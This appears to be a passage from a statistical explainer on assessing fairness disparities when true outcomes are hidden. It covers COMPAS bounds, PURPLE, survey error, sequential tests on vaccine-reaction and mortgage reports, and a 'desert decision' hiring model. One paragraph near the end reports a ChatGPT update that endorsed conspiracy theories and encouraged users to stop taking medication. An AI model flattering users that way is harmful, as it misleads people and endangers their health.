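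Obradović also formalises an assumption weaker than random recording, the "tendency to wrongly agree". It holds that when the laboratory test is wrong about someone, the rapid test is more likely than not to make the same mistake, for instance because both use a nasal swab. For COMPAS, this means that at least half of the reoffenders whom police miss have low scores. White defendants' false negative rate would then be between 48.3 and 60.0 per cent, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Precision would be at most 76.5 per cent instead of 93.8. The assumption is plausible if people who avoid arrest after release also avoided it before, because a short criminal record tends to lower a risk score.

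Other researchers use outside knowledge instead of extreme assumptions about the hidden cases. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) model the recording process with probabilities based on what researchers already know about it. When researchers know little, they can use the same model to see how much the predictions depend on their guess about that process.

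Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used national surveys to estimate how many offences led to no arrest, then added simulated offences to the arrest records of people in Harris County, Texas. They compared the scores that four risk tools gave to black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and records. With arrests alone, black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 per cent of each tool's range. With the simulated offences included, the difference grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 per cent. This answer is much more definite than bounds could give, but it depends on national arrest rates applying to one Texas county and on the researchers' rule for deciding who committed the hidden offences.

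Fawkes and colleagues made bounds easier to calculate for other problems. An analyst draws a diagram of which variables influence which and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. Software then finds the largest and smallest disparity consistent with the data. It can account for several faults at once. On a standard income dataset, the gap in error rates could reach its maximum possible value when 5 per cent of labels were wrong and 5 per cent of the population was missing.

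Fawkes and colleagues also tested models on 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Comparisons of the share flagged were the most robust, followed by comparisons of false positive and false negative rates, then precision. They conclude that even small biases can make a fairness assessment meaningless. That conclusion is reasonable for the models they tested, which they had trained to have almost no measured gap. A handful of hidden cases can change a gap near zero, as happened with COMPAS's calibration, but COMPAS's 20-point gap in false negative rates would remain with any number of hidden white reoffenders.

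## How wrong can each approach be before its verdict changes?

Bounds give the range of results possible if the hidden cases could be anyone. To get a single figure, an assessor must rely on either a survey or an assumption about the records, and both can be wrong. Each kind of error multiplies the estimated relative prevalence by some factor, so an assessor can compare them on the same scale.

### One scale for two kinds of error

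Suppose a survey's figure for group A is m_A times the true prevalence, and its figure for group B is m_B times the true prevalence. Dividing one by the other gives

survey's ratio = (m_B × π_B) ÷ (m_A × π_A) = true ratio × (m_B ÷ m_A)

An error that affects both groups equally cancels.

The data-only method, PURPLE, assumes equal risk at equal features. If people in B actually have k times the risk of people in A with the same features, the true prevalence in B contains a factor k that PURPLE leaves out, so

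data-only ratio = true ratio ÷ k

The true ratio in the running example is 2. The table shows what each approach would estimate.

| Size of the factor | Survey's ratio if m_B ÷ m_A has this value | Data-only ratio if k has this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.33 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The approach whose factor is proportionally closer to 1 has the smaller error. Suppose a survey correctly estimates incidence in A at 8 per cent but estimates it in B at 12 per cent instead of 16. Then m_B ÷ m_A is 0.75, and the estimated ratio is 1.5 instead of 2. Estimated precision in B is 60 per cent instead of 80, and the estimated false positive rate is 6.8 per cent instead of 3.6. The data-only ratio would have a larger proportional error only if k were above 1.33 or below 0.75.

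The disparity would disappear from the estimate only if m_B ÷ m_A were a half or k were 2. But an assessor knows the estimate, not the truth, and has to work backwards. If the estimated ratio is 2, prevalence could be equal in the two groups only if the survey's m_B ÷ m_A were 2, or if people in B had half the risk of people in A with the same features.

An assessor who has both estimates can divide the survey's ratio by the data-only ratio, which gives (m_B ÷ m_A) × k. If the survey's ratio is 1.5 and the data-only ratio is 2, the result is 0.75, so at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that either is right. For example, if m_B ÷ m_A were a half and k were 2, both approaches would find no disparity.

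An error common to both groups can still reverse a comparison of false positive rates. In the earlier variant where the tool flags 1,800 people in B, a survey that understated both prevalences by the same proportion would make B look worse off than A if its figures were less than about 60 per cent of the true ones.

### What the records reveal about k

No test that uses only the observed records can detect a k that is the same for everyone in B, however many people the records cover. With random recording within groups, the records depend only on k multiplied by B's recording rate, so doubling one and halving the other would not change them. When Shanmugam and colleagues simulated a higher risk at equal features in the group with the higher prevalence, PURPLE underestimated the disparity every time.

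PURPLE's checks can detect a k that varies with features, but only if the records contain enough cases. Suppose k is 1 for people with the symptom and 1.5 for people without it. B's records would then contain about 37 cases without the symptom instead of 25, a barely statistically significant difference.

Passing such a check is evidence that k is roughly constant, but not that it is close to 1. If k were 2 among people with the symptom and 3 among those without it, the mismatch would be the same as if the values were 1 and 1.5. Uneven recording can also hide variation in k. If k were 1.5 among people without the symptom but doctors recorded those cases only two-thirds as often, the records would show no mismatch.

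### Is an error that large plausible?

A k other than 1 means that the groups differ in something that affects risk but is missing from the records. Suppose an unrecorded factor multiplies risk by f and affects a share q_A of people in A and q_B of people in B, whatever their recorded features. Then

k = (1 + (f − 1) × q_B) ÷ (1 + (f − 1) × q_A)

If the estimated ratio is 2, prevalence is equal in the two groups only if k is 0.5. To make k that low, a factor that triples the risk would have to affect, for example, 80 per cent of people in A and 15 per cent in B. A factor that doubles the risk would have to affect everyone in A and nobody in B. Someone who knows the two groups would probably have noticed differences this large. If the doubling factor affected 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, k would be 0.875 and the true ratio would be 1.75.

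A recorded feature can serve as a benchmark, as diabetes did in the study of Paxlovid. In the running example, the symptom multiplies risk by five and affects 25 per cent of A and 75 per cent of B, so the formula gives 2. To explain away the whole disparity, an unrecorded factor would therefore have to matter as much as the symptom but be more common in A.

The same calculation shows how large a violation would overturn each of Shanmugam and colleagues' estimates for intimate partner violence. In the table, k is the named group's risk divided by its comparison group's risk, among women with the same recorded diagnoses.

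| Group | Estimated relative prevalence | k at which prevalence would be equal |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid | 2.44 | 0.41 |
| Legally unmarried | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| In central counties of large cities | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| In the poorest quarter of postcodes | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| On Medicare | 0.37 | 2.7 |

For Medicare, any violation probably goes in the opposite direction to the one in the table. Falls explain more injuries among older women, so the same injury is probably weaker evidence of partner violence. That would make k less than 1 and the true ratio lower than 0.37.

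For a survey, the assessor has to ask how much more likely the survey is to find a case in one group than in the other. Suppose it reaches 95 per cent of A's cases and 90 per cent of those answer honestly, while for B the figures are 85 and 75 per cent. The survey then finds about 86 per cent of A's cases and 64 per cent of B's, so m_B ÷ m_A is about 0.75. None of these faults is extreme, but together they reduce a true ratio of 2 to about 1.5.

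Estimating k requires information about hidden cases in both groups. Shanmugam and Pierson had some of this information when they applied PURPLE to 448,000 online comments, because several people had rated each comment. The dataset labelled a comment toxic only if a majority of its raters did. Among comments without that label, those PURPLE ranked as most likely to be toxic had a larger share of toxic ratings. This suggests that PURPLE could find hidden cases, but the comparison pooled comments about different groups. To estimate k, an assessor would have to compare ratings between groups at the same predicted risk, and the raters would have to judge comments about both groups by the same standard.

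### Adding sampling error

These break-even values treat the estimates as exact. If the survey interviewed 500 people in each group, its ratio of 2 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.9 from sampling error alone. A systematic error of a factor of 1.4, rather than 2, would then make the survey compatible with equal prevalence. The records cover 20,000 people, so the data-only ratio has a narrower interval of about 1.9 to 2.1.

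If the assessor also allows for a systematic error of up to a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the ranges for the true ratio become 1.1 to 3.6 with the survey and 1.5 to 2.7 with the records. Both still support the verdict that the condition is more common in B, although the survey barely does. More interviews would narrow the survey's range, but more records would hardly improve the data-only estimate, because most of its remaining uncertainty comes from k.

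### Harm reports without an incidence figure

A similar calculation works for databases where people report harm, such as reports from loan applicants who believe a bank wrongly refused them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* proposes comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the bank. This requires knowing the makeup of that population, but not how common the harm is.

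A group's overrepresentation is its share of the reports divided by its share of the population. By Bayes' rule, this equals the number of reports per group member divided by the number per person in the whole population. Reports per person are the share of people harmed multiplied by the number of reports per harmed person. Therefore

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the population average. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the same number for the population, and it includes mistaken reports. If overrepresentation is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then

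relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of applicants but 17.5 per cent of reports, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. If its relative reporting is at most 1.25, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Its risk could be no higher than average only if its relative reporting were 1.75 or more.

The method can miss a harmed group that reports less than others. In the running example, groups A and B each make up half the people and half the recorded cases, so neither is overrepresented. But prevalence in B is 16 per cent, a third above the average of 12 per cent. B's cases are only 0.75 times as likely as the average case to be recorded, which exactly cancels the higher prevalence.

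Chance can also cause false alarms, and the risk grows if an administrator runs an ordinary significance test as each report arrives. The researchers therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the administrator checks the data.

In one of these tests, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new report will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of the population. The test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in. With a threshold of 17.5 per cent and the largest bet allowed, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.825, and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. If the group's true share is no higher than 17.5 per cent, the stake should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. An administrator who tests 29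 groups and waits for a stake of 290 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of any false alarm.

### Tests on vaccine reactions and mortgages

The researchers tried these methods on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They used the US government's database of reported vaccine reactions and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2, which assumes that unaffected people in any group report at no more than twice the population's overall reporting rate.

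The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With β at 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April, so the conclusion would have held even if news coverage had led unaffected young men to report at nearly three times the overall rate. Later analyses confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

The researchers knew in advance which reaction to look for, although they note that case studies in early 2021 might have prompted the same search. An administrator monitoring 1,000 possible reactions would need the stake to reach 290,000 instead of 290, but this would take only about twice as many reports because the stake grows by multiplication. The population figures were also approximate. The government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers assumed that men made up the same share of vaccinated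 people at every age.

Their second test used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large mortgage lenders. The researchers counted an applicant as harmed if a lender refused them even though their debts were low relative to their income. No database of complaints existed, so they simulated who would report a refusal. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and looked for groups with at least 1.2 times the average risk. These are the results for the betting test, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports.

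| Who reports a refusal | Highest relative reporting in any group | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with low debts | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with high debts | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

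The first group flagged had an average relative risk well above 1.2, even when most reports came from people whom the lenders had reason to refuse. But a β of 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of 1.2 only if no group's relative reporting exceeds 1.5, a condition that failed in the last two rows. To keep the guarantee with relative reporting as high as 2.7, β would have to be 3.24. With β at 1.6 and reports mostly from people with high debts, a faster test that relies on a large-sample approximation raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05, below 1.2.

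In the simulation, people with similar debts were also equally likely to report, whatever their group. Real groups may differ in their willingness to report, which would add to the variation in relative reporting. A high relative risk in this test does not prove discrimination, because the test measures the share of a group's members who had low debts and were refused. A group with more low-debt applicants can therefore score higher even if lenders treat everyone alike.

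Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*) propose similar databases for AI systems and say that public ones are not yet in mainstream use. Complaints on social media sometimes serve the same purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues point out that social media complaints mainly reveal problems that spread well online. They are even less suitable for comparing groups, because nobody knows the makeup of the population that might have posted.

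### When the truth is what someone deserved

In hiring, the missing truth may be a judgement about what an applicant deserved, which no survey of incidence can supply. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, define the "desert decision" as the one a person deserves for their actions, efforts or abilities. They treat the employer's actual decision as a faulty record of it and make three assumptions:

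- **Equal desert at equal features:** applicants with the same relevant features are equally likely to deserve a callback, whatever their group.
- **One-sided errors:** employers never call back undeserving applicants from the disadvantaged group and never reject deserving applicants from the advantaged group.
- **A neutral signal:** some feature helps predict who deserves a callback but does not affect how employers depart from what people deserve.

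Suppose employers call back 40 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones from the disadvantaged group, and 60 and 40 per cent from the advantaged group. Let τ be the share of applicants of a given strength who deserve a callback, d the share of deserving disadvantaged applicants whom employers reject, and e the share of undeserving advantaged applicants whom they call back. Then

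disadvantaged group's callback rate = τ × (1 − d)

advantaged group's callback rate = τ + (1 − τ) × e

With one τ for strong applicants and another for weak ones, there are four equations and four unknowns. In the solution, 50 per cent of strong applicants and 25 per cent of weak ones deserve a callback, and d and e are both 20 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also give formulas for each assumption being wrong by a stated amount. The table applies them to this example.

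| Departure from the assumptions | Strong disadvantaged applicants who deserve a callback | Weak ones who do | Deserving disadvantaged applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Advantaged applicants deserve callbacks 10 points more often at equal features | 45% | 22.5% | 11% |
| The same, but 20 points more often | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Employers call back 5% of undeserving disadvantaged applicants | 47% | 20% | 20% |
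| Deserving disadvantaged applicants are 10% likelier to get a callback if strong | 53% | 29% | 24% of strong, 31% of weak |

Every row fits the same callback rates exactly. The implied discrimination disappears when the groups' deserving shares differ by 20 points, which equals the gap in their callback rates. If the errors are not quite one-sided or the signal is not quite neutral, the error in the estimated deserving share grows roughly in proportion to the departure from that assumption.

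The data can contradict the assumptions, for instance if the advantaged group has fewer callbacks at some combination of features. Otherwise, the assessor has to judge how large a departure is plausible. Zhang and colleagues also let a decision-maker set a difference in desert as a policy choice, rather than treat it as a possible error, to give a disadvantaged group extra support.

Their simulations show that a larger sample cannot replace this judgement. They estimated the share of decisions that differed from what people deserved, with 95 per cent intervals. When the errors assumed to be impossible happened 10 per cent of the time, the intervals contained the true share in 85 per cent of simulations with 2,000 people and 84 per cent with 4,000.

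Zhang and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to American employers, with names assigned at random. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6 per cent of decisions (interval 0.85 to 2.36 per cent) were not what the applicant deserved.

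This estimate is half the raw gap of 3.2 points, as the equations imply when the groups are the same size and have the same mix of features. It therefore hardly depends on the neutral signal. A real difference in merit could explain the estimate away only if applicants with white-sounding names deserved callbacks 3.2 points more often, which is implausible because the names were assigned at random.

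The division of the 1.6 per cent between discrimination and favouritism is less secure. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to discrimination against applicants with Black-sounding names, especially for jobs as sales representatives. Their neutral signal is a quality grade that the original researchers gave each résumé and that employers did not see. But the analysis already accounts for listed skills, honours and experience. If these capture everything relevant on the résumé, the grade adds no information about who deserves a callback. If they don't, the grade reflects something else on the résumé, which employers could see and which might affect how much they discriminate. Zhang and colleagues report that mild or moderate violations of their assumptions changed the results little, but severe ones could change them substantially.
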